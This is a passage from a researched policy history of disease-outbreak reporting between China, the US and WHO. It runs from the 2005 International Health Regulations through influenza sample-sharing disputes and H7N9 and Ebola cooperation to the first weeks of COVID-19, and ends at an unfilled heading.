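China broke no international rule by keeping silent about SARS. The International Health Regulations in force in 2003 required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had adopted them in 1951 and last changed them in 1981. WHO could investigate an outbreak only with the government's consent. Members had been trying to revise the text since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. They adopted the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* on May 23, 2005, and the new rules came into force on June 15, 2007.

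Under these rules a government that learns of a dangerous event proceeds as follows:

1. Local health workers report unusual illness or deaths to the national authorities.
2. The national authorities assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
3. They use a decision chart, Annex 2, to judge whether the event might be an international emergency.
4. If it might, they notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through an office called the National IHR Focal Point.
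5. They then keep WHO informed of case numbers, deaths, laboratory results and the measures they have taken.

Four diseases skip the chart. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, of polio from the wild virus, of human flu from a new subtype, or of SARS. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several others, officials must always work through the chart. They also use it for any other event that might concern other countries, including one whose cause nobody knows. The chart contains four questions:

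- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. The WHO text breaks each question into smaller ones. A yes to any of the smaller questions about restrictions counts as a yes to the whole question, and one of them is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. Inquiries from international journalists can therefore help create a duty to report an outbreak.

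WHO no longer has to wait for a government to report an outbreak. It may use unofficial reports, such as those from doctors, newspapers or GPHIN, and ask the government to verify them. The government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. In 2003, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued travel warnings with no explicit rules to guide her.

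The director-general can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern." This is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected government and a committee of experts, but the government cannot veto the decision. WHO can then recommend measures on travel, trade and treatment. States do not have to follow these recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

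The Regulations contain no penalties, and WHO cannot enter a country uninvited. Governments that disagree about the rules can negotiate, ask WHO's director-general to mediate, or go to arbitration if both sides accept it. Governments that respond to an honest report with excessive travel bans must explain them to WHO, but WHO cannot punish them. *The New International Health Regulations* (2007), a journal article published the year the rules took effect, identified enforcement and poor surveillance in developing countries as the main difficulties. WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024 but added no penalties.

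In terms of the reporting rule, the Regulations raised p and did little to change the other quantities. The 24-hour limit also leaves room for delay, because it starts at the assessment, not the first patient. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005* protocol, the British focal point seeks the health department's approval before notifying WHO, even of a disease that must always be reported. Requiring approval is not sinister, but each approval gives someone a chance to hesitate.

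### SARS under the new rules

The table shows what the new procedure would have changed in 2003. It applies the four questions to what Chinese officials knew when the secret report reached the provincial bureau on January 27.

| Question | Known by January 27, 2003 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Severe pneumonia, with hospital staff among the sick | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | No known cause, and doctors spoke of a "strange disease" | Yes |
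| Risk of international spread? | Cases in several cities of a province bordering Hong Kong, but the report did not call the disease highly contagious | Arguable, and plainly yes by late February |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Little foreign attention yet, though a plague outbreak in India in 1994 had alarmed other countries | Arguable, and plainly yes by mid-February |

Two answers are yes, so the government would have had to notify WHO. With 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, the deadline would have been January 30, 12 days before China reported the outbreak and 22 days before the sick doctor checked into the Hong Kong hotel. Hong Kong's hospitals might have used those three weeks to prepare for a pneumonia that infected medical staff.

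The same procedure would have made less difference in December 2002 and April 2003. In December the Chinese authorities answered WHO's questions, and their answer about flu would have satisfied the new rules. By April they had already notified WHO. The false figures for Beijing would have broken the duty to keep sending accurate information, but nobody could have penalized the authorities for it.

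The list of always-reportable diseases might not cover the next such virus either, because it names SARS but not other new coronavirus diseases. Officials who find one of those have to work through the four questions, and whether WHO is told depends on how serious and contagious they judge the disease to be.

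## Influenza samples and the Ebola response, 2004–2018

When a government reports an outbreak, other countries still need samples of the virus to make a vaccine. The 2005 Regulations do not expressly require anyone to share them. Flu laboratories had been exchanging viruses for half a century when China and then Indonesia stopped sending some of theirs in the mid-2000s.

### How the influenza network works

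Flu viruses change so fast that last year's vaccine may not work against this year's strains. Manufacturers need about six months to make a new vaccine, so they need to know well before each winter which strains it should contain. WHO founded the global influenza network in 1952, with the United States among its first members. From the outset, the network tracked the disease, exchanged viruses and chose vaccine strains, as Hay and McCauley (2018) recount in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*.

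Each country names a laboratory as its national influenza center. The center receives swabs from patients with flu-like illness or severe chest infections, checks them for influenza and tries to grow the virus. In its *Operational Guidance on Sharing Seasonal Influenza viruses*, WHO asks national centers to send a representative subset to a collaborating center, one of a few laboratories equipped for detailed comparison. In the mid-2000s the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia hosted the centers that analyzed other countries' samples. WHO now lists seven collaborating centers, along with four regulatory laboratories that help turn the chosen strains into vaccines.

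The main comparison uses antibodies from ferrets. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognize a virus stop the clumping. Technicians infect a ferret with the current vaccine strain, collect its antibodies and mix them with a newly arrived virus and red blood cells. If the cells still clump, the vaccine will probably protect people poorly against the new virus. Technicians need the virus itself for this test. They can rebuild it from its genetic sequence, but that takes time.

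The directors of the collaborating centers meet twice a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one, and WHO recommends strains for vaccines. The centers also prepare candidate vaccine viruses, versions of the chosen strains that factories can grow. They do the same for dangerous animal strains in case one begins to spread among people.

Nobody can compel a national center to send samples. In 2025 fewer samples reached US CDC in Atlanta. Two former US CDC officials, Daniel Jernigan and Demetre Daskalakis, told New England Public Media (2025) that the American withdrawal from WHO caused the drop because it left foreign laboratories unsure whether Atlanta would still share data with them. But WHO saw fewer samples going to the other large laboratories too, so the withdrawal may not fully explain the drop.

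### H5N1 and the price of a sample

The exchange worked well for seasonal flu, which every country has. H5N1 bird flu was harder, because only the countries with outbreaks had the newest strains. H5N1 jumped from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed a third of those it infected. Investigators suspected it had come from southern China, and in 1998 the Chinese government let in a WHO mission that included US CDC staff. The hosts had closed the live-bird markets and showed the visitors a video of a high-tech farm instead of a typical one. One of Seligsohn's sources called the visit a "complete whitewash." Much of the evidence came from researchers in Hong Kong, who quietly crossed the border and by 2006 had collected more than 50,000 animal samples from six provinces.

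H5N1 returned in 2004, and governments began to weigh what a sample was worth. The reporting rule needs a change here. Once a country has reported cases, everyone knows it has the virus, so p, the chance of discovery, no longer matters. A government sends a sample if

B + C > K.

Here B is what a country gets in return for sending a sample, C is the penalty for refusing, and K is the drawbacks of sending it, which may include lost scientific credit, lost commercial value, paperwork and objections from other ministries. WHO cannot punish a refusal, so C is little more than bad publicity, and the country will not send the sample unless B is nearly as large as K.

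In China, the obstacles to sharing influenza samples were mostly credit and paperwork. The agriculture ministry had shared no animal samples since 2004. *The WHO awaits bird-flu samples from China* (2006) reports that in March 2006 WHO was waiting for about 20, and that its officials blamed Chinese academics who feared losing recognition if they gave up their material. China kept sending genetic sequences throughout. That November, China complained that foreign researchers had published work on its bird samples without proper credit, so the academics' fear had some basis, at least in China's view.

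By September 2006 the samples had still not left China. US CDC wanted them shipped as "undiagnosed" because those forms took less time. The ministry wanted "diagnosed," which could take weeks to approve, although the packing was the same for both. CIDRAP's *Way cleared for China to share H5N1 samples* (2006), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the two sides settled on "diagnosed." The ministry had meanwhile told China Daily (2006) that the delay was the American side's fault. At the end of the month the samples were on their way to Atlanta, which many scientists saw as a breakthrough, according to Reuters' *China shares bird flu samples in 'breakthrough'* (2006). The samples came from wild birds that had died at Qinghai Lake in April 2005, 17 months earlier.

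US CDC found China's health ministry easier to deal with, but it also stopped sending human samples. The ministry sent two viruses in December 2005 and four in May 2006, then none for a year, while it reported six more cases. In May 2007 two more reached the United States, according to CIDRAP (2007). China did not send a third, from a 24-year-old soldier who had died in 2003, because the procedures for sharing the army's samples were complex. The army had also kept its SARS figures from civilian officials in 2003.

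Indonesia had a plainer grievance. In August 2006 it promised to publish its H5N1 sequences freely, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia, FAO, OIE pledge to publish H5N1 data* (2006). In February 2007 it revealed that it had stopped sending the viruses themselves, because drug companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. B was close to zero for Indonesia because it supplied the viruses, but richer countries would get the vaccines in a pandemic.

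Other developing countries supported the refusal, and the fairness argument for it was hard to rebut. But it also disadvantaged Indonesians, since laboratories use samples to check whether a virus has become resistant to the drugs patients are taking. In late March Indonesia agreed to resume sharing. In return, WHO promised to write new rules and, until then, to give no samples to drug companies without the source country's approval. In May WHO's assembly set up a working group on the rules and approved an international stockpile of pandemic vaccines.

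Keiji Fukuda, a US CDC flu specialist during SARS who had since moved to WHO, said that part of the wider problem was unequal access to vaccines. CIDRAP's *China said to be withholding H5N1 virus samples* (2007) points out that this does not explain China's conduct, because China made its own flu vaccines for birds and people. A remedy designed for Indonesia was therefore unlikely to change China's conduct much.

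### The 2011 Framework and GISAID

In 2011, after four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A company that wants these viruses from the network signs a contract with WHO promising benefits such as a share of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a yearly contribution.

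The contracts bind the companies, but the Framework does not oblige any country to send a virus. Bollyky and Fidler (2018) write in *The decline in virus sample sharing is not just about China* that worldwide sharing rose after the Framework began, peaked in 2013 and then fell by half. WHO investigated and attributed the fall to complicated export procedures, governments' political decisions about sharing, and some officials' mistaken belief that a sequence could replace a sample. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that recognizes each country's sovereignty over genetic resources in its territory, took effect in 2014, and several countries complained that it hindered sharing. The peak coincided with the first outbreak of a new bird flu in China, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

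GISAID, a database of flu sequences that opened in 2008, dealt with the complaint about credit. Older public archives such as GenBank let anyone download a sequence anonymously and publish work on it. GISAID's users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the virus, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with unregistered people. Laboratories keep their rights in the sequences they upload. Scientists can therefore release a sequence before publishing their own paper and still expect recognition, which lowers K. A dispute arose in 2023 over whether users had honored these terms for sequences from a market in Wuhan.

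Easier sharing of sequences may have made samples harder to get. An official who has approved a sequence's release can reasonably feel that the country has done its part. In addition, the Framework's contracts apply to physical samples, so a company that works from a sequence alone may owe nothing in return. This gap has come up again in the benefit-sharing talks since 2025.

### Joint surveillance and the 2009 pandemic

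While governments argued over samples, US CDC was helping China to collect far more of them. In 2004 it signed a new agreement with the Chinese National Influenza Center, the flu laboratory of China CDC. China's flu surveillance depended on sentinel hospitals, which report how many patients have flu-like illness and send swabs to a network laboratory. In 2000 China had 8 network laboratories and 31 sentinel hospitals. By 2005 it had 63 laboratories and 197 hospitals, and during the 2009 pandemic it expanded to 411 laboratories and 556 hospitals, according to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019).

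The Chinese government paid for most of this, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009. US CDC mainly provided training. Fifteen Chinese flu specialists spent one to 18 months in Atlanta, and with American support the Chinese center gave lectures to 2,320 staff and hands-on laboratory training to 450. From September 2007 a US CDC flu specialist worked in Beijing. The network processed about 38,000 specimens in 2006 and about 455,000 in 2014.

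Seligsohn argues that WHO's standards gave Chinese scientists clear targets, which they could use to win support inside their own government. The main target was to make the Chinese laboratory a collaborating center, and in October 2010 it became the world's sixth. China had previously sent hundreds of samples a year to Atlanta for analysis. Now that it could do the same work in Beijing, it had less to gain from sending them.

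Shu and colleagues helped run the program, and they naturally describe it as a success. They name one persistent weakness, poor coordination with China's animal-health authorities. The same problem had held up the H5N1 bird samples, and a decade of joint work between the two health agencies did not fix it.

In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus emerged in North America, and the United States had the information that China needed. Directors and experts from the two agencies began regular conference calls. US CDC sent the virus's genetic sequence to the Chinese laboratory, which quickly developed test kits. The laboratory supplied the kits to others across China and gave them free to 13 other countries. US CDC later estimated that the pandemic killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people worldwide.

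The exchange went smoothly partly because the United States had little to lose by sharing. The virus was spreading openly in American cities, so there was nothing left to conceal, and sending a sequence required no export license. The exchange let China count its own cases. The episode shows that the working ties could function well when the government with the information had no reason to withhold it.

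### H7N9: openness in 2013, missing samples by 2017

On February 26, 2013, clinicians reported a Shanghai family with severe pneumonia to the city's disease control center. The cause was H7N9, a bird flu not previously found in people. On March 31, China notified WHO of three human infections and posted the virus's sequences on GISAID. *Early response to the emergence of influenza A(H7N9) virus in humans* (Vong, O'Leary and Feng, 2014) gives a day-by-day account.

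Three days later the government set up a task force of 16 ministries under its health commission. On April 6 Shanghai's mayor closed the live-poultry markets. The Chinese laboratory sent the virus to five collaborating centers and to institutions in Britain and Hong Kong on April 8, according to China CDC's *China shared Human Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Strains with WHO* (2013), or on April 10, according to Vong and colleagues. Later that month a team of Chinese and foreign experts, including one American, visited Beijing and Shanghai. Infection Control Today's *International H7N9 Assessment Team Completes Mission to China* (2013) reported that Fukuda called China's response "exemplary."

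That praise needs qualifying. Thirty-three days passed between the alert in Shanghai and the notification. Shu and colleagues write that China reported the first case within a week of its national laboratory receiving the specimen, so most of the delay came before the specimen reached Beijing. China CDC did not publish its own early risk assessments, and details arrived late that would have helped to judge whether the virus was spreading between people. Vong and colleagues worked for WHO's China office and China CDC, both of which took part in the response. Even so, scientists identified H7N9 within four weeks of the alert, compared with about five months for the SARS virus.

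H7N9 returned every winter. The fifth wave, from October 2016 to August 2017, was the largest, with 759 reported infections and 281 deaths. Some strains had become deadly to chickens, and the most common strain now differed from the one in existing vaccines (Kile, Ren and colleagues, 2017, *Increase in Human Infections with Novel Asian Lineage Avian Influenza A(H7N9)*). The United States had stockpiled 12 million doses of a vaccine that was now a poor match for that strain.

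US CDC wanted the new viruses to check whether flu drugs still worked against them. According to Scientific American's *Human Cases of Bird Flu Are Surging*, Jernigan, then head of the agency's influenza branch, said in February 2017 that China had shared no samples with the United States since early in the outbreak. He added that scientists at China CDC were open with their foreign colleagues, but other parts of the Chinese government had to approve shipments.

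In August 2018 The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples for more than a year. The official statements that followed are hard to reconcile. A US CDC spokesperson told Fortune that the agency had received "a majority" of the samples it had requested (Fleishman, 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year*). WHO said that five H7N9 viruses had reached US CDC since May (Shan and Wang, 2018, *China sharing virus samples, WHO says*). A China CDC official mentioned a shipment in July, but records of it appeared in the international tracking database only after the newspaper story, and senior American officials said that it had not arrived. Most likely there was a long gap, some viruses were sent in mid-2018, and the "majority" included samples from earlier years.

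| | Spring 2013 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported human infections | 135 in the first wave | 759 in the fifth wave, then a single case by August 2018 |
| Sequences | Posted on the day China notified WHO | Still shared, including 160 from mainland patients in the fifth wave |
| Samples | Sent to five collaborating centers within ten days | A gap of more than a year, according to US officials |
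| Decisions in China | Task force of 16 ministries, led by the health commission | Requests went through a commerce department |

The trade war, which many people blamed, may have prolonged the gap in sharing H7N9 samples, but it did not start it. American officials were already complaining in February 2017, before the tariffs of 2018, and Bollyky and Fidler trace sporadic sharing back to 2013. China also refused to share samples with Britain, citing "safety considerations," according to Poultry World's *China 'withholding' H7N9 virus sample* (2018). The size of the threat does not explain the gap either, since samples were missing even during the worst wave.

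The best-supported explanation is that the authority to approve shipments had moved. Jacqueline Katz, who directed the collaborating center at US CDC, said in March 2017 that new Chinese regulations had sent requests for samples to a commerce department outside China CDC, according to CIDRAP (2017). Katz thought the two sides had found a way to speed up the process, but this proved too optimistic. WHO also blamed the number of ministries involved. Katz and WHO both had reason to be tactful toward a partner they depended on, and their explanation does not easily explain why China sent samples to South Korea in 2018, as Bollyky and Fidler point out.

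Other things had changed too, though the evidence for their effect is thinner. In 2013 the virus was new, Chinese leaders were paying attention, and a task force could settle disagreements between ministries. By 2017 H7N9 was returning every year, and China could do more of the work itself. For the new wave, China's collaborating center made a candidate vaccine virus from a Guangdong strain, while US CDC made one from a virus found in Hong Kong. The missing samples therefore slowed American work but didn't stop it, and the epidemic ended before anyone needed the vaccine. Bollyky and Fidler warn that the world could be less lucky with another strain.

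Working contacts between the two health agencies were at least as strong in 2017 as in 2013. Through them, the agencies kept sharing sequences and case reports, because China CDC controlled that information. But the contacts were not enough to get virus samples shipped once another ministry had to approve the shipments.

### Ebola in West Africa

Ebola, a virus that causes a severe and often fatal fever, began to spread in Guinea at the end of 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people, most of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO declared an international emergency on August 8, 2014. Three days later, William Liu, a China CDC scientist, was in Guinea's capital with two colleagues. They trained local health workers to use protective equipment that China had donated. Liu describes three such trips in *On the ground in Western Africa* (2016).

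China's risk of an Ebola outbreak at home was fairly low. According to *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, Beijing acted because it had large economic and political interests in Africa and feared that imported cases would disrupt major international events it was about to host. It also quickly expanded its aid after critics said it was doing too little. The American effort was much larger. About 4,000 US CDC staff took part, according to Seligsohn, and the United States also sent a great deal of equipment.

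The two countries' teams worked together most closely in Sierra Leone, where China ran a laboratory outside the capital, Freetown, and US CDC ran one in the town of Bo. China CDC had money and people but little experience with Ebola, and US CDC had that experience. American and Chinese laboratory scientists had worked side by side in China since 2006, and in Sierra Leone they jointly trained local staff and supplied resources. *Global Disease Detection*, a review of the American program behind that work, credits the earlier relationship with making the cooperation possible. The program had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the teams did not have to learn each other's methods during the epidemic.

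The earlier relationship cannot fully explain this cooperation, though, because the same two agencies were failing to move H7N9 samples from Beijing to Atlanta at about the same time. Working in a third country removed the obstacles that had made cooperation difficult inside China. Neither government had an outbreak of its own to explain in Sierra Leone, so L, the loss from reporting, fell on the host country. Neither had to let the other's investigators into its hospitals or markets. Each could also take credit at home and in Africa for helping, much as Washington and Moscow had during the smallpox campaign.

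It is harder to say how much this mattered compared with urgency. Thousands of people were dying of Ebola in late 2014 and early 2015, whereas that winter's H7N9 wave, the third, brought 224 reported infections. An emergency in China had also led to openness in the spring of 2013, but the openness about samples lasted only weeks. The joint work in Africa, by contrast, led the two governments to agree in 2015 to support a new Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which the African Union opened in 2017.

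The project revived the dispute over samples. Officials told Seligsohn that Americans grew uneasy about Chinese interest in African samples in the last years of the Obama administration. Some suspected that China wanted DNA to track individuals, and others that Chinese biotechnology companies would profit from it. Seligsohn found no public evidence for either suspicion, and thinks the first became mixed up with real sales of Chinese surveillance equipment to African governments. US CDC had been asking China for viruses for decades and regarded its own requests as ordinary science, but American officials looked for another motive when China asked for samples in Africa.

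## Staff cuts and the first months of COVID-19, 2017–2020

While China was holding back H7N9 samples, the United States was withdrawing the people who ran its joint health work with China. US CDC's Beijing office shrank from about 47 staff when Donald Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, according to *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, a March 2020 Reuters story in The Business Standard. Most of the staff had already left when a new coronavirus appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019.

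### What the United States withdrew from Beijing

The fact-checker Jon Greenberg obtained the CDC's figures for each program (*Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, 2020).

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
| HIV/AIDS program | 1 American, 10 Chinese | None |
| Program for new outbreaks | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | 5 Chinese |

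The loss of the program for new outbreaks was the cut most relevant to COVID-19, because the program trained epidemiologists and watched for unfamiliar diseases. The three Americans who remained were a country director, a flu specialist and an information technology expert.

One of the lost posts was held by an American who worked inside China CDC and advised China's training program for field epidemiologists. Linda Quick, the last person in the post, learned during the trade dispute that it would end in September 2019 and left that July, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020).

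Other American agencies also reduced their presence in China. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, closed all its foreign offices in 2018, including one in Beijing whose head had unusually good contacts among Chinese scientists. The Department of Agriculture moved the manager of an animal-disease program out of China the same year. USAID, the American aid agency, closed its Beijing office in 2019. Funding for its PREDICT program, which searched for unknown animal viruses in China and many other countries, ran out that September.

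Funding was one reason for the withdrawal. After the West African Ebola epidemic, Congress had given US CDC about $600 million to help other countries detect new diseases, and that money was due to run out in 2019. In January 2018 the agency told its staff that it would concentrate on ten countries, which did not include China. The White House did not ask Congress to replace the money. Politics was another reason. A US official told Reuters that the White House had pressed agencies to stop funding work in China because it saw the relationship as one-sided. When the American ambassador, Terry Branstad, defended the work, an administration official told him to "get with the program."

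China also made the work harder. USAID said it had lost much of its access to Chinese officials, and Bouey points to new Chinese laws that restricted foreign organizations to reduce Western influence. Meanwhile, Chinese health authorities cut the budget of China CDC, the country's disease-control agency, from $157.5 million in 2015 to $40 million in 2019.

The US CDC insisted that the cuts had not hindered the American response to the coronavirus. Trump called an earlier Reuters story about the adviser's post "100 percent wrong," but the agency confirmed that it had ended the post, citing China's "excellent technical capability." Chinese epidemiologists were far more capable than in 2003, partly because Americans had helped to train them. But the adviser had also provided information to the United States, and China's progress did not replace that source. The day after Trump's remark, the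 agency said that its director, Robert Redfield, had decided to add a program director for global health threats to the Beijing staff.

### From the first cluster to WHO's question

On December 24, 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old pneumonia patient to Vision Medicals, a genetic-testing company in Guangzhou. The company telephoned on December 27 to say it had found a new coronavirus. The same day, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia. She thought it unlikely that all three would fall ill at once unless the disease was infectious. These dates come from *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology the Congressional Research Service compiled from public reports in 2020.

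On December 30 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and someone leaked each one online within minutes. That afternoon Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a lab report that identified a patient's infection as SARS. The report was wrong, but the new virus is closely related to the one that causes SARS. Ai circled the finding in red and sent a picture of it to colleagues. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, who passed it to his former classmates.

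The reporting system China built after SARS seems to have contributed little. Bouey cites several reports that George Gao, the director of China CDC, learned of the outbreak from his group chats.

On December 31, Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, confirmed that the leaked notices were genuine and published a story. A reader posted a machine translation on ProMED, the email list that had carried the rumor from Guangzhou in 2003, and WHO staff in Geneva saw it there. The health commission made its first public statement the same day, reporting 27 cases. China CDC later counted 104 cases in December, 15 of them fatal.

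WHO formally asked China to verify the reports on January 1. The Regulations allow 24 hours for a reply, but Chinese officials did not brief WHO until January 3, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may never have notified WHO on its own initiative.

Even so, only a week passed between Zhang Jixian's report and the briefing, compared with 33 days between the first alert and the notification for H7N9 in 2013, when there were more American health staff in Beijing. Reporting was faster in 2019 mainly because the chance of discovery, p in the reporting rule, had become very high. Private companies were sequencing patients' samples and doctors were sending pictures by phone, so there was little point in denying that an outbreak existed.

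### The genome and the order not to publish it

Officials could still control the details. On January 1 Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors. On January 2 a hospital official told Ai Fen not to discuss the cases with anyone, even her husband. On January 3 the police made Li Wenliang sign a reprimand. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), in a timeline hostile to the Chinese government, says a provincial health official ordered companies on January 1 to stop testing samples and destroy those they had. The Congressional Research Service also lists this order, but only as reported.

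On January 3, 2020, China's National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, forbade laboratories to publish anything about the disease without permission and told them to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them. Commission officials later said that they wanted to prevent an accidental release and to have four state laboratories check one another's results. That is a reasonable explanation for moving samples of an unknown virus out of commercial laboratories, but a poor one for withholding the genetic sequence, which cannot infect anyone.

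Several laboratories already had that sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory that specializes in coronaviruses, completed it on January 2. China CDC completed its own on January 3, according to a paper by its scientists, although the government's timeline gives January 7. A group led by Zhang Yongzhen at Fudan University in Shanghai completed the sequence on January 5 and warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious.

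The Wall Street Journal broke the news on January 8 that the cause was a new coronavirus, and Chinese state television confirmed it the next day. On January 11 the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted the Shanghai group's sequence on an open website on the group's behalf. China CDC and two other state laboratories published their own sequences within about a day. On January 12 Shanghai's health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification." They gave no reason, so nobody could establish whether it was a punishment for publishing.

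The Associated Press reconstructed these days from interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), published in the Los Angeles Times. China did not release the genome until more than a week after three state laboratories had it, a delay the AP blames on strict control of information and rivalry among Chinese laboratories. Because of the delay, scientists in Bangkok who found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand announced the case, the first outside China, on January 13.

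In the meetings, WHO officials complained about how little they knew. Gauden Galea, who headed the Beijing office, said Chinese authorities were giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears" on state television. In public, WHO praised China's openness. FOX 13 Seattle's *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020) reports that officials did this to coax out more information and avoid getting Chinese scientists into trouble. The praise may have helped WHO keep its access to China, but it also gave other governments a falsely reassuring picture.

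### The sequence that nobody noticed

One copy of the genome had reached the United States before any of these orders. On December 28, Lili Ren, a virologist at a state institute in Beijing, submitted it to GenBank, the public archive that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs. The virus came from a 65-year-old market vendor whom doctors had swabbed four days earlier.

GenBank's staff check whether submissions are technically complete, not whether they are medically important. Three days after Ren submitted the sequence, they asked for missing details and warned that they would delete the submission unless the details arrived by January 14. VOA's *Chinese Researcher Submitted COVID Virus Sequence 2 Weeks Before China Made Data Public* reports that Ren did not reply and that GenBank removed the sequence on January 16. By then another group had published a nearly identical sequence.

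House Republicans obtained the records from the US health department and released them in January 2024. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, they cite the records as proof that Beijing's account could not be trusted, but concede that the United States had the sequence and "apparently had no idea."

The concession is at least as important as the accusation, because it means that a Chinese state scientist tried to publish the genome on an American website before the government in Beijing had been told of the outbreak. Nobody knows why she did not answer GenBank's request. The commission's January 3 ban is an obvious possible reason, but there is no direct evidence that it was.

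It is also uncertain how much an earlier release would have helped. Mueller's *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* reports comments from two virologists. Jesse Bloom says that work on vaccines could probably have begun two weeks sooner. Kristian Andersen points out that one patient's sample could not prove that the virus was causing the outbreak, though it would have been a reasonable guess. In late December almost nobody outside China would have known to search an archive of hundreds of millions of sequences for a coronavirus, but someone could have done so after January 3, once Gao had told Redfield about the pneumonia.

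### When officials knew that it spread between people

The two directors first spoke about the outbreak on January 3. Redfield emailed Gao the next day to offer American specialists, and repeated the offer in a formal letter on January 6. American Oversight, a group that obtains government records, has published part of the letter, in which Redfield proposed sending experts in laboratory work and epidemiology. Neither government has disclosed a reply.

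The US embassy in Beijing thought China was being much more open than it had been during SARS, according to a cable of January 7 that the conservative group Judicial Watch published in 2022 as *PRC Response to Pneumonia Cases Shows Increased Transparency Over Past Outbreaks*. But the embassy still had no dates of onset, description of the patients or case definition, and without these it could not judge the risk to the United States. China CDC answered questions by pointing to the three notices that Wuhan had already published. Some contacts told the embassy that they had orders not to discuss the outbreak. A local virologist said that the authorities would not be allowed to talk about it and had to rely on international media.

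Gao and Redfield spoke again on January 8, but neither director raised a public alarm. Gao acknowledged that the virus was probably contagious among people and became emotional, according to a New York Times investigation in The Japan Times (2020). The account comes from two people who had heard Redfield's version of the call. China's official timeline mentions only a conversation about technical exchanges and cooperation.

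Gao later said in an interview quoted by National Review that Chinese experts had no evidence of human-to-human spread in early January but "already suspected" it. China CDC sent teams to Wuhan around January 1 and on January 8, and both concluded after talking to local health officials that the disease was not passing between people. The teams counted only patients with a link to the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked, so they were unlikely to find cases that had spread between people elsewhere. China CDC later accused the local authorities of concealing infections among medical staff.

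Politics in Wuhan also affected the case counts. The city's health commission published no updates from January 6 to 10, while the city legislature was in session. On January 11 the commission cut its total from 59 cases to 41. It reported no new infections from January 12 to 17, while the provincial legislature met. Residents had little reason to avoid one another, and on January 18 more than 40,000 households held their annual shared banquet.

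A third team, under Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, visited Wuhan on January 19. By then patients with no link to the market had appeared abroad. Zhong announced on January 20 that the disease was spreading between people and had infected medical workers. The same day, Xi Jinping ordered officials to make the epidemic a priority. Three days later the authorities closed Wuhan's transport links, but by the mayor's estimate five million people had already left.

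The United States confirmed its first case on January 21. On January 27 the US health secretary, Alex Azar, again offered to send experts, but no US CDC team went. On January 22 and 23, WHO's emergency committee had split over whether to call the outbreak an international emergency. It reconvened on January 30, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and WHO's director-general, Tedros, declared the emergency.

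The table separates what people in China knew from what they made public.

| Information | First known in China | First public | Who released it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of unexplained pneumonia | December 27–30 | December 30–31 | Leakers and Chinese journalists, then the city | Police action against "rumors" |
| Cause is a new coronavirus | December 27, by a company | January 8–9 | The Wall Street Journal, then state television | Ban on unauthorized publication |
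| Genetic sequence | December 28 at the latest | January 11 | Zhang Yongzhen's group, then state laboratories | The same ban |
| Spread between people | Suspected on December 27 | January 20 | Zhong Nanshan, with official approval | Concealed cases and a narrow case definition |
| Virus samples | By January 2 | WHO was still asking on January 28 | Nobody in January | Order to hand over or destroy samples |

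The pattern fits the reporting rule fairly well. Officials disclosed information quickly when outsiders could find it on their own, and slowly when only hospitals and laboratories in China had it. But the rule does not show whether a delay came from concealment or ignorance, and both occurred in this outbreak. The national experts were wrong about human-to-human spread partly because local officials had misled them.

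### Would more staff have changed the outcome?

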